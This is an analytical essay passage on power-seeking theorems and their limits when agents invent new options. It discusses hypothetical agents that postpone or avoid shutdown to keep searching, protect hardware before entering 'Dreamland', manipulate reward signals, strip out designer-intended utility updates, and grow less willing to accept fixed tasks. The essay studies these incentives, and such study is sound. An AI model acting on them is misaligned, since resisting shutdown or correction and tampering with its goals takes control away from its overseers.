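No goal defined over the old list of outcomes favours building, because the list omits the things that would make building worthwhile. Splitting every outcome into four doesn't change the fractions, so extra detail matters only when some outcomes are split more finely than others. This is usually the case for inventions, because people know their gardens well but know little about what a new workshop will produce. A modeller who groups all the new outcomes into one state called "something unforeseen" gets the result in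 the last row.

The flip also depends on treating the four gardens as unrelated. If a goal gives all four the same utility, the split changes nothing. Suppose some goals have a separately drawn utility for each variant and the rest have the same utility for all four. Building then still wins the count unless more than 11 in 15 goals are of the first kind. So the modeller needs to know which differences matter to the agent, and a list of outcomes doesn't include that information.

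### When inventing forecloses nothing

If building the workshop rules out no existing options, then c = 0 and the new option set includes the old one. For any goal over outcomes, the best outcome the agent can reach after building is at least as good as the best it could reach before. This is Tarsney's inclusion relation applied to an invention, and it holds for a list of any size. It also holds if outcomes are split, since every variant of an old outcome is still available after building.

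But the result is only that no goal does worse. In the example with c = 0, building is better for 6/16 of goals and makes no difference for the other 10/16, whose best outcome was available anyway.

These ties become losses if we subtract the same small penalty from the utility of every outcome that the agent reaches through the workshop. However small the penalty, at least 10/16 of goals now favour not building, so building wins the count only if the new outcomes outnumber all the old ones. If the utilities are uniform between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.05, the share of goals that favour building falls from 37.5% to about 22%. Building does better when we average utility than when we count goals. Before the penalty, the workshop raises the expected utility of the best available outcome from 10/11 to 16/17, so building is still worthwhile on average with a penalty of up to about 0.03.

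Risk has a similar effect. Let p be the probability that construction goes wrong and leaves the agent with an outcome of utility 0. If the best available outcome has utility V without the workshop and W with it, the agent should build only if (1 − p)W > V, which means p < 1 − V/W. With V = 10/11 and W = 16/17, p must be below about 3.4%. If the agent's favourite outcome was already available without the workshop, V equals W and no risk is acceptable. Tarsney's stricter relation, interiority, rules this case out, but plain inclusion allows it.

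Inventions also probably always rule out some outcomes. If outcomes include the history that led to them, building a weapon rules out every outcome in which nobody ever built it, and some people care about that. The argument also requires the old outcomes to keep their utilities. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities won't change, which is a strong assumption for an agent whose invention may alter how it thinks. He sets aside agents that dislike gaining power as such, but suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should consider this dislike no more likely than a liking for power.

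### Lists without end

If agents never stop inventing options, the list of outcomes may be infinite. Suppose we number the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and want to give each the same probability. If that probability is positive, the total is infinite, and if it is zero, the total is zero. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so no uniform probability distribution over these outcomes exists.

The workshop example relied on each outcome being equally likely to be the best. On the endless list, if utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each outcome has probability zero of being the best, so with probability 1 there is no best outcome. No outcome has a utility of 1, but the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes, with or without the workshop. It could still do so if it lost every second outcome on the list, so under these assumptions neither the gain nor the loss changes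 how close to 1 it can get.

Comparing goals within an orbit also fails to give a meaningful majority when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that going left leads to the multiples of 1,000 while going right leads to all the others. Take a goal that gives one outcome utility 1 and every other outcome 0. Swapping utilities can move the 1 to any other outcome, so the orbit contains infinitely many goals that favour left and infinitely many that favour right. Turner and Tadepalli define "most" by comparing the sizes of these two groups, but both are the same size as the set of whole numbers, and multiplying that size by 999 doesn't change it. If we extend their definition to this orbit, most goals favour right over left, and most also favour left over right, by any finite factor we choose.

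One could instead work out the proportion of the first N outcomes on each side and let N grow, but the result depends on the order of the list. The original order gives 999 to 1 in favour of going right, but if we renumber the outcomes so that left and right alternate, the ratio becomes 1 to 1. Inventions do arrive in some order, but that order depends on what agents decide to work on, which the theorems were supposed to help predict.

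Continuous outcomes do allow even probabilities, but these depend on the choice of scale. Suppose an agent makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If all side lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimetre. If all volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely, only an eighth do. This is a form of the state-splitting problem that adding more detail cannot remove.

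Even for a single, fully specified goal, an endless list of options may leave the agent without an optimal policy. Suppose an agent can spend n years improving a machine, earning nothing during that time, and then run it forever for a reward of 1 − 1/(n + 1) a year. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future always does better by waiting another year, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. The shutdown theorem compares optimal policies for agents of this kind. Discounting would solve the problem here, because at some point another year of delay would reduce the agent's total discounted reward.

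Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't require optimal policies or assume a finite environment. But they say they don't currently see how to apply it to cases such as infinite-state partially observable Markov decision processes, where the agent sees only part of the state and has to act on its history of observations. An inventor is normally in this situation, because she can't see most of what her materials could do.

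Their theorem can be used in a very large environment if the goals depend on only a few features. In one of their examples from Montezuma's Revenge, the reward is a weighted sum of four kinds of item the player may be carrying at the end: keys, swords, torches and amulets. If training produces an agent that stays in the first room with the key, swapping the weights of key and sword can produce one that leaves to get the sword. The permutations act on four weights, however many screens the game has. This approach replaces a fixed list of states with a fixed list of features, so if a player could forge a fifth kind of item, none of the four weights would apply to it.

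### A world in which everything is new

In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner quotes an objection from a commenter called ofer that shows what the counting argument requires of the environment. In ofer's example, a student writes about everything she does in a blog that nobody reads, and the state includes the blog's text. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state. The diagram of states becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of successors, and ofer concluded that all the states have equal POWER.

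The reasoning is easy to check in a small case. Suppose the agent has two actions at each of three steps, which gives eight final states, and only the final state matters. Whichever action it takes first, it can still reach four final states. If their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of the four is worth 4/5 on average, so both actions lead to the same POWER and each is optimal for half of the goals. (In a finite tree, strictly speaking, POWER is equal among states that are the same number of steps from the start.)

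Every action in this tree takes the agent to a state it has never seen before, so novelty alone produces no tendency to seek power. A tendency appears when some actions lead to more final states than others. If one of the two first actions kills the agent and leads to a single final state, 4/5 of goals favour the other action. If one of them gives the agent a device that allows three actions at each of the two remaining steps, that action leads to nine final states and the other leads to four, so 9/13 of goals favour getting the device. If every path offered an equally productive device, the tendency would disappear.

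To show that agents in an open-ended environment will tend to seek power, one has to show that they can create more from some positions than from others, not just that new things keep appearing. It is very plausible that a living agent can create more than a dead one, and that an engineer can create more with a laboratory than without one.

A long record of the past, such as the blog, cancels the power-seeking tendency only if the agent can keep writing different things into it whatever happens, even after the agent is destroyed. An ordinary blog would stop at that point, and a security camera would film a broken robot doing nothing. Death would then lead to fewer states than survival, and the usual counting argument would apply.

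### Encodings and ghosts

Turner argues, in a response also published as *MDPs are not subjective*, that modellers are not free to draw states as they like. An agent's designer decides which inputs count as states, such as a Pac-Man screen or a camera image, and which outputs count as actions, such as a number sent to a motor. The real environment then determines which state follows which action. If the next state depends only on the current state and the latest action, the designer's choices and the environment together determine the MDP.

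Critics had asked why one couldn't model the ghost that kills Pac-Man as 5 googolplex different terminal states. Turner replies that this makes a false claim about the agent's encoding, because it implies that reward functions could assign a different reward to each of these deaths. He accepts that if they could, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

This answers the garden example well. Whether there is one garden or four depends on whether the agent's encoding distinguishes roses from vegetables, and we can find that out by examining the agent. Two agents with different encodings may get opposite verdicts about the same workshop, but each verdict is a matter of fact. But we have to guess an agent's encoding if we want to forecast what it will do before anyone has built it.

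The answer also keeps the state set fixed if the agent's states are camera images, but the condition about the next state then fails. A camera with a million pixels has a finite number of possible images, and every future invention will appear in them as some pattern of pixels. But an image of a closed box doesn't show whether there is a working engine inside, so it isn't enough to predict what happens next. Turner thinks his point carries over to partially observable environments. In those models, however, the states are the hidden situations behind the images, and the agent's encoding doesn't determine how to divide these up.

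The counting argument is harder to apply when an agent revises its own encoding. Suppose the agent in the example can't yet tell the gardens apart but plans to install a sensor that can, and that it already has utilities for the six new outcomes. Under its present encoding, 6/16 of goals favour the workshop and 2/16 oppose it, compared with 6/22 and 8/22 under its later one. Turner's method gives one MDP before the change and another after it, but no rule for which to use when the agent makes a decision now whose effects last beyond the change. The modeller could add the agent's encoding to the state, but would then need to list every encoding the agent might ever adopt.

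One way to choose is to ask which utility function the agent uses to judge the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. A "realistic" agent foresees changes to itself but judges the future by its present utility function. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present utility function, but doesn't foresee the changes. In the example, a realistic agent would ignore the difference between roses and vegetables, even though it knows it will care about that difference later, so the count of 6/16 against 2/16 applies. For a hedonistic agent, the relevant count is 6/22 against 8/22.

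### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a kind of state splitting to argue against the theorems. He starts from one of Turner and colleagues' examples, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave but within which it can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state in Dreamland is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything that either room offers. The theorem then implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as good as entering either room.

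Thorstad sees a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because designers only need to tell their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathizes with this response, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument, because the reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown was that shutdown is only one state.

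The second response seems right to me about realistic goals, and it has fewer drawbacks than he supposes. Suppose the two rooms offer five lasting outcomes between them and Dreamland offers 95. If a goal's utilities are drawn separately for each outcome, the best outcome is in Dreamland 95% of the time. If the goal treats all of Dreamland as a single outcome, Dreamland is best only one time in six. People mostly train agents to do things in the outside world, such as writing software or moving parcels, and such goals don't depend on which sheep the agent counts in Dreamland. Counting only the outcomes that goals distinguish brings back the tendency to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland.

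However, this reply makes the argument depend on the claim that goals distinguish many outcomes in the rooms and few in Dreamland. The theorems don't establish that claim.

Relying on Dreamland for safety also has practical problems. An agent that retires there does no work, so its developers would probably retrain it until it no longer went there. A real Dreamland also needs a computer and electricity. In Thorstad's model nothing can interrupt Dreamland, but a real agent that cared about its internal states would have a reason to protect the hardware before it went in, and perhaps to add more. Each additional bit of memory doubles the number of internal states a computer can be in. If we count raw states, buying memory is one of the most effective ways to create options, which is a good reason not to count them.

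### Permuted goals

Thorstad's deeper criticism is that permutations of a goal are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the goal it has, regardless of what it would do with a rearranged version. In his example, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though many rearrangements of these numbers would make it do something else.

Thorstad doubts that an agent could easily have had one of the permuted goals, or that many agents from similar training would have one, though he considers this the most natural way to connect the permutations to behaviour. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have grown up with that goal. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500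 raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from 1 in 2 to 18 in 24, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

The criticism applies especially to lists that grow. In the workshop example, the share of goals that favour building is m/(k + m), which approaches 1 as the number of new outcomes, m, increases. A modeller can therefore make the tendency look as strong as she likes by listing more things the workshop could make, without learning anything more about the agent's goal.

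The best reply is that the permutations describe our ignorance of the agent's goal, as Tarsney intends, and not its psychology. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough for someone worried about catastrophe. But we usually do know something about an agent's goals, because people chose its training. Turner and Tadepalli's version can partly account for this. It needs only the swaps used in the proof to turn realistic goals into other realistic goals, so other rearrangements can be unrealistic. Swapping the rewards for an apple and a cherry meets this condition easily, unlike swapping the rewards for helping and robbing.

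An agent's attitude to inventions is more uncertain, because nobody can train it on outcomes that nobody has thought of. Thorstad, by contrast, learned not to rob old ladies from a society that had seen robberies. It would still be wrong to treat the agent's attitude to new outcomes as random. A person who objects to robbery will probably object to a new kind of theft once she understands it. Her values for new outcomes therefore depend on how she relates them to old ones, and permutations ignore those relations.

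Thorstad also objects that the theorems support the wrong conclusion. The argument that AI could be catastrophic requires agents to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, but the theorems are about agents putting themselves in a good position to achieve their goals, such as drinking green tea or saving the whales. He adds that money would help with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This point applies to the informal argument more than to the theorems. A reward function in an MDP is meant to include everything the agent cares about, so an agent that shares Thorstad's concerns gives a low reward to states in which it has robbed a bank. His first point still holds, because avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity.

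### Values for things no goal mentions

All the counts in the workshop example assumed that the agent's goal gives a utility to each new outcome. But where does that utility come from if nobody had conceived of the outcome when the goal was formed?

De Blanc (2011) gives the best-known treatment of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology. If the agent's goal is defined in terms of one ontology and the agent then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, suppose an agent that believes in classical physics is supposed to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it has to work out what its goal now requires before it can plan.

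Defining the goal by what the agent perceives avoids the problem, since the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want an agent to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent whose goal is defined by the signal may manipulate the signal instead.

De Blanc proposes translating the utility function U, which is defined on the states of the old model, into the new model. He constructs a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average of U over that distribution. The function φ should depend only on how the two models work, not on the names of their states. De Blanc also constructs a function in the opposite direction. He chooses the two functions together so that, after states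 are translated, each model's predictions about the results of actions and about what the agent will see match the other's as closely as possible.

De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five. It can only see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. His program started from random values and improved them step by step. In the best of ten runs, it matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle place with the old second and third places, with probability about one half each. As hoped, the translated goal gives utility 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else. If the old second and third places had had utilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the new middle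 place would have had a utility of about 0.5.

Under this method, a translated utility is an average of old utilities, so it can never be higher than the highest of them. De Blanc doesn't discuss what this implies for an agent that creates options. In the workshop example, the agent could already bring about any of the ten old outcomes with certainty, and none of the six new ones can now be better than the best of those ten. The share of goals for which building is strictly better therefore drops from 6/16 to zero. Building is still worse for any goal whose best outcome it rules out, unless one of the new outcomes translates entirely into that outcome.

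If new options are valued by translating them into old outcomes, inventions are valuable only as means to those outcomes. Suppose the agent had a 60% chance of getting its favourite old outcome, and the workshop offered something that translates into that outcome for certain. Building would then be worthwhile. This fits Bostrom's account of better technology as an instrumental goal.

Under other goals, new things can rank above everything on the old list. One example is the rule "make as many paperclips as possible". If the best old outcome contains a thousand paperclips and the workshop can make a million, the new outcome ranks far higher. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes goals of roughly this type for agents that learn their models. The designer writes specifications before the agent has learned its model, and the utility function applies to whatever objects in the model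 match them. The designer then doesn't have to list a machine that makes paperclips from seawater, because the specification only has to match the paperclips. But the specification may miss something the designer would have included, or match something she would have rejected.

So the count in the workshop example depends on how the agent extends its goal. If the values of new outcomes are drawn independently, they are unrelated to anything the agent knows, and the count favours building as m grows. Under translation, new outcomes are valuable only as ways of getting old ones. Under a rule, their value depends on what the rule measures, so a workshop may produce many new things but nothing of value to the agent.

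De Blanc presents his method as ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, which rules out many inventions, since a new tool often gives its owner new actions. In the corridor example, the agent notices a fifth place that was there from the start rather than creating one. De Blanc leaves open a question closer to invention: how should an agent extend its goal if its designers give it a single model but specify utilities for only some of its states?

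The agent also may not want to extend its goal as its designers intended. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recommends that an agent update its utility function along with its model as it learns, because both only approximate what the designers meant. But the agent may conclude that it should remove these updates because they would lower its score by its current utility function. The book treats this as an inconsistency in the agent's design, and makes the updates part of the agent's definition rather than actions it chooses to maximise future utility.

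## When does it pay to search for options one does not know of?

An agent can't choose an option it has never thought of, but it can suspect that such options exist and spend time looking for them. Computer scientists and economists have studied when this search is worthwhile. Their work concerns one agent with one set of preferences, so unlike the power-seeking theorems, it doesn't rely on counting goals.

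### Unaware or only uncertain

Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, uses the example of Hal, who will get a new phone in six months, to distinguish uncertainty from unawareness. Hal may be uncertain which of two phones he will prefer, because he doesn't know what they will cost. He may also be unaware of a third phone, meaning he has never heard of it. The difference matters if he has to leave instructions today for his mother, who will buy the phone for him. His instructions can allow for different prices, such as "buy the first phone if it is cheaper, and otherwise the second", but they can't mention the third phone.

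Piermont calls people introspectively unaware if they are unaware of something and know that they are. He proves that someone who is fully aware, in a world with finitely many states, can always find a plan of this kind that is as good as waiting. So if Hal would pay to postpone his choice rather than commit to any plan at all, he must be introspectively unaware. The test assumes that plans cost nothing to write, and real people may also delay because planning is tedious. (Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, also uses choices over time, in his case to separate unforeseen events from events whose likelihood is ambiguous.)

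Unawareness also differs from giving something a probability of zero. The survey *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) points out that an empty remark such as "this might or might not happen" can change the decision of someone who hadn't thought of the event, but tells nothing to someone who has considered it and ruled it out. In the survey's example, a basketball fan who doesn't know how Vancouver did against Sacramento knows that he doesn't know. But if he has never thought of the league putting a team in Toulouse, he doesn't know whether it will, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.

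Standard models can't represent the second case. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the set of states, which serves as both the modeller's description of the world and the agent's. A model of unawareness has to keep these two descriptions separate.

### An action called "explore"

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) models the search for unknown actions in Markov decision processes. The model specifies all the states and actions, and which of them the agent knows about at the start. The agent can use only the actions it knows, plus a special action called "explore". Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action that was available all along. The reward for exploring can depend on whether it reveals an action. In chess, exploring corresponds to thinking, which uses up time if no good move comes to mind.

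Unknown states cause fewer problems than unknown actions, because an agent that knows its actions can find new states by trying them. If an agent does not know that it is missing any actions, it never looks for them, and the modeller can leave them out. The model is therefore about agents that know they may be missing actions.

D(j, t) is the probability that the t-th attempt to explore in a state succeeds, given that j actions remain to be found there and the first t − 1 attempts failed. How D changes with t depends on the kind of search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so D rises. A mathematician looking for a proof may think success less likely the longer she fails, so D falls. If each attempt tests a random candidate from a fixed pool, D stays constant.

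Halpern and colleagues give an example in which an agent knows almost everything and may still never do well. There are one state and two actions. The agent knows the first action, which yields a reward of r₁ per step. It also knows that exactly one other action exists and yields a higher reward, r₂, but it doesn't know what that action is. The t-th attempt to discover it succeeds with probability D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², which is 1/4 for the first attempt, 1/9 for the second, and so on.

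The chance that attempt t fails is

1 − 1/(t + 1)² = t/(t + 1) × (t + 2)/(t + 1).

To get the chance that the first t attempts all fail, we multiply these together. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)). The chance of having found the action after t attempts is therefore

t / (2(t + 1)).

This is 25% after one attempt, 45% after nine and 49.5% after 99. It never reaches one half, so the agent's expected reward per step cannot exceed (r₁ + r₂)/2, however it searches.

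### How fast the chances may shrink

The general result depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … over all attempts. If no single attempt is certain to succeed and the sum is finite, there is a fixed shortfall from the best possible average reward that no algorithm can be sure to avoid in every environment compatible with what the agent knows. If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to play near-optimally, meaning its average reward comes as close as we like to the best possible, with a probability as close to 1 as we like.

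Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, the chance that all attempts so far have failed is at most e⁻ˢ, where S is the sum of their chances of success. This chance goes to zero if S grows without limit, but some chance of permanent failure remains if S levels off.

How fast the sum grows determines how long the search takes. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) states that an agent can learn near-optimal play in polynomial time if and only if the sum over the first T attempts grows at least as fast as some multiple of ln T. Polynomial time means time bounded by a fixed power of quantities such as the number of actions and the required reliability. If the sum grows only like ln ln T, the time needed is exponential. This table shows four cases with one missing action.

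| Chance that attempt t succeeds | Sum over all attempts | Found within 9 attempts | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 every time | Infinite, grows like t | 9% | 459 |
| 1/(t + 1) | Infinite, grows like ln t | 90% | 99 |
| 1 − ln(t + 1)/ln(t + 2) | Infinite, grows like ln ln t | 71% | About 10³⁰ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | About 0.64 | 45% | Impossible |

Early success is a poor predictor of long-run success. After nine attempts, the search in the third row is far ahead of the search in the first row, but it needs about 10³⁰ attempts to become 99% reliable, while the first-row search needs fewer than 500.

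Halpern and colleagues also provide an algorithm, URMAX, that learns near-optimal play whenever this is possible. It treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward, so it tries everything. It also explores in each state until it would almost certainly have found any missing action. The number of attempts this takes is the smallest M for which D(1, 1) + … + D(1, M) is at least ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the chance of failure the agent will accept. With ten states, δ = 0.05 and a 1% chance of success on each attempt, M is 669.

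URMAX doesn't need to know how many actions are missing or how large the rewards can be, since it starts with low guesses and raises them. But it does need to know D, which is a demanding requirement for an agent that can't describe what it is looking for. Nine failures in a row have a probability of 10% in the second row of the table and 55% in the fourth, so they are some evidence for the fourth. But whether the sum is infinite depends on attempts the agent hasn't made yet.

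### When an attempt is worth its cost

Near-optimal play here concerns average reward over an unlimited future, so any finite amount of searching is free in the long run. It isn't free for an agent that discounts. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step with the action it knows and would earn 2 with the missing one, and that each attempt to explore takes a step and earns nothing. With discount rate γ, an attempt with success probability p increases expected reward if

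p × γ/(1 − γ) > 1.

The left side is the expected gain from the next step onwards, and the right side is the reward the agent gives up now. If γ is 0.95, p has to be more than 1/19. In the example with D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², the agent should then make up to three attempts, which give it a 37.5% chance of finding the action. With γ = 0.99 it should make up to eight, and with γ = 0.75 it should make none.

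So searching can be worthwhile even when the theorem rules out learning near-optimal play. Conversely, if every attempt has a 1% chance of success, the theorem guarantees that a persistent agent will learn to play near-optimally, but with γ = 0.95 the agent shouldn't make even one attempt. Whether to search depends on the agent's patience, the size of the likely improvement and the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Whether the sum is infinite matters mainly to an agent with unlimited patience.

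### Teaching a robot to walk

Rong and colleagues applied the model to a simulated humanoid robot, the DARwIn-OP, which has 20 joints. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, five metres away, by any means. An action was a sequence of four postures lasting about half a second in total. In one setting, six leg and ankle joints could each take three positions, so there were (3⁶)⁴, or about 282 billion, possible actions. Most of them made the robot fall over. An action was useful if it moved the robot without a fall, and the robot counted as unaware of a useful action until it had found it by exploring.

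The experiment consisted of three 24-hour trials. Two used blind search, one with two positions per joint and the other with three. In the third, a human expert gave the robot hints, including a ready-made way of standing up and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. Together the trials produced more than 15 gaits that took the robot to the edge without falling. The fastest moved the robot backwards at 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the best known speed for this robot.

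For comparison, random sequences of actions produced no stable gait in 24 hours, and the robot never got further than 0.342 metres. A second method, which looked for useful actions and repeated each one, found one stable gait, at 0.0058 metres per second.

The hints seem to have mattered more than the size of the search space. The trial with hints had the largest space, about 6.6 trillion possible actions, yet the robot found 180 useful ones, compared with 131 and 89 in the blind searches. Bad hints made the robot do worse than blind search. With only one trial per setting, these differences could partly be luck. The experiment shows that a machine can find ways of moving that nobody programmed. But the researchers had defined all 282 billion possible sequences by choosing the joints and positions, and a fall in the simulation didn't damage the robot.

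### Keeping the menu long

In economics, Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) studies people who choose a set of options now and one option from that set later. Suppose someone must choose a menu today for a dinner months away. If she knew what she would want, a menu would be worth as much to her as its best dish, so a menu of curry and eggs could not be better than both the curry-only menu and the eggs-only menu. If she strictly prefers the longer menu to each of the shorter ones, she must be unsure which dish she will want.

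Kreps showed that under mild conditions, such a person chooses as if she valued a menu x by

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s).

The sum is over possible future tastes s, the maximum is over the dishes b on the menu, and U(b, s) is how much she would enjoy dish b if she had taste s.

Kreps's formula has much the same form as POWER, since both average the value of the best available option over many goals. POWER uses goals that a modeller thinks agents might have, while Kreps's formula uses goals that a single agent thinks it might come to have. Thorstad objected that permuted goals don't motivate anyone, but possible future goals do affect what this agent chooses now. An agent that is certain of its future goals and circumstances has no such reason to keep many options open.

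*Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (Kreps 1992) applies the same mathematics to events that people can't name in advance. People who expect surprises won't commit to a complete plan, even one that covers every case they can foresee, because they want some freedom to adapt. How much freedom they want shows how seriously they take the surprises. On this reading, s stands for whatever might change their preferences.

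One difficulty is that different sets of future tastes can explain the same choices. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three dishes and a person who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. Two different sets of tastes fit this preference.

| Possible future taste | Curry | Dumplings | Eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, taste 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First set, taste 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First set, taste 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
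| Second set, taste 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second set, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second set, taste 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3 with the first set and 3, 5 and 6 with the second, so the ranking is the same.

In 2001, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this by adding lotteries to the menus. Suppose a menu offers curry or a coin toss between dumplings and eggs, and someone adds a coin toss between curry and dumplings. With the first set of tastes, the menu is worth 2 before and after. With the second, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, so the person would pay something for the addition. They show that choices of this kind determine an essentially unique set of future tastes, as long as each taste obeys expected-utility theory. The size of the set then measures how uncertain the person is about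 what is coming. (Some of their conditions were too weak, and Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) supplied stronger ones in a correction to the paper.)

They also drop Kreps's assumption that a longer menu is never worse. People sometimes gain by limiting their own options in a negotiation, or want to avoid temptation, or find a long menu too hard to think about. An agent may therefore have good reasons to give up options, even when it expects surprises.

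Dekel and colleagues leave open whether there is anything the person in their model fails to foresee, since she may have a full list of her possible future tastes. Either way, the dishes are on a fixed list. The model therefore covers surprises about how much listed options will be worth, but not options missing from the list. Piermont's Hal faces missing options, and for him flexibility means being able to buy a phone that isn't on any menu he could write today.

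### Changing beliefs after a discovery

An agent that searches also has to know what to believe when it finds something new. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the agent learns that some states are false, sets their probability to zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest, but it cannot add a new state.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for additions to the acts and consequences a person knows. They build the list of states from these acts and consequences. Each state specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, while discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8.

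People can discover a new consequence of a familiar act, as Europeans did after Columbus's voyages when they learned that sex could give them syphilis. They can also discover a new act with familiar consequences. Financial options were one such act, since traders already knew about making and losing money.

Their rule is that the states a person already considered possible keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a mining company thinks a hill contains copper with probability 50%, tin with 30% and nothing with 20%. It then learns of a metal it had never heard of and gives it a probability of 10%. The other three must now share 90% in the same ratio of 5 to 3 to 2:

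| What the hill contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 50% | 45% |
| Tin | 30% | 27% |
| Nothing | 20% | 18% |
| The new metal | – | 10% |

When an agent learns of a new act, by contrast, each old state splits into several new ones, according to what the new act would do, and these divide the old state's probability among them. So an agent that learns of a new tool keeps its beliefs about what its old tools will do.

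The rule is sensible if the discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities, but sometimes it does. If the new metal usually occurs alongside tin, learning about it should make tin more likely relative to copper. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later relaxed the rule so that a discovery can also rule out states that once seemed possible.

The rule doesn't determine the 10%. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine what probabilities a person should start with either. This is fair, but it means that the rule helps an agent only after the discovery. To decide whether to search, the agent needs a probability and a value for things it can't yet describe. In a later model by Karni and Vierø (2014), a person assigns a probability to discovering unknown consequences and a utility to those consequences, which may not exist. Good's method for estimating how often new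 species turn up could supply the probability in some cases. The utility is harder to justify, and it could be negative for an agent that expects most surprises to be bad.

### Reasons to stay active and uncommitted

Being switched off ends an agent's search, so an agent that expects to find valuable options has a reason to avoid or postpone it. This can apply even to goals that favour shutdown on the fixed list. Suppose the Pac-Man agent that gives death a utility of 10 and the two fruits 5 and 0 thinks it has a 5% chance of finding an outcome worth 20 if it stays alive a while, and that it can still let the ghost kill it if it finds nothing. Its expected utility is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 if it searches first and 10 if it dies at once. It will search as long as the disutility of searching is less than 0.5.

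But this agent only postpones its death, because it goes to the ghost once further attempts are no longer worthwhile. It would go straight there if searching carried a risk of more than 5% of losing the ghost and ending up with nothing. Its own survival would also matter less if other agents or people were searching and would use what they found for its goal.

The reason to search is strongest when the missing option is a new means to a familiar end. In the previous section, an agent that valued new outcomes by translating them into old ones could never rank a new outcome above its best old one, but it could still gain from a more reliable way of getting that old outcome. The model of Halpern and colleagues fits this case well because its agent lacks an action. An agent has no reason to search if it can already secure its favourite outcome and doesn't expect to find a better one.

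Expecting unnamed options also gives an agent a reason to keep its means flexible. For example, a carpenter who expects to learn new designs may leave some timber uncut, even though cutting it now for a known design would be cheaper. Hal's willingness to pay for delay reflects the same kind of preference, and that willingness could grow as he learns. In Piermont's example, Hal's mother wants to hire him for the summer to write a program, and the best programming language for it is one he doesn't know about. If she told him about it, he might realise how much else he was missing, expect more from a summer on his own and turn the job down. So she doesn't tell him, although using the language would have been better for both of them. An agent that reasoned like Hal would become less willing to commit itself with each discovery, which is a concern for anyone who wants it to accept a fixed task.

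These results do not show that agents with most goals will search or keep their options open. The theorems about exploring establish what reward an agent can achieve given D, and the economists' theorems establish what a person's choices reveal about her expectations. One could try to count the goals for which searching is worthwhile, but the count would depend on the discovery probabilities, the discount rate and the values of the undiscovered options. A modeller who knew all the hidden actions could do this, but the agent and a forecaster missing the same actions could not.

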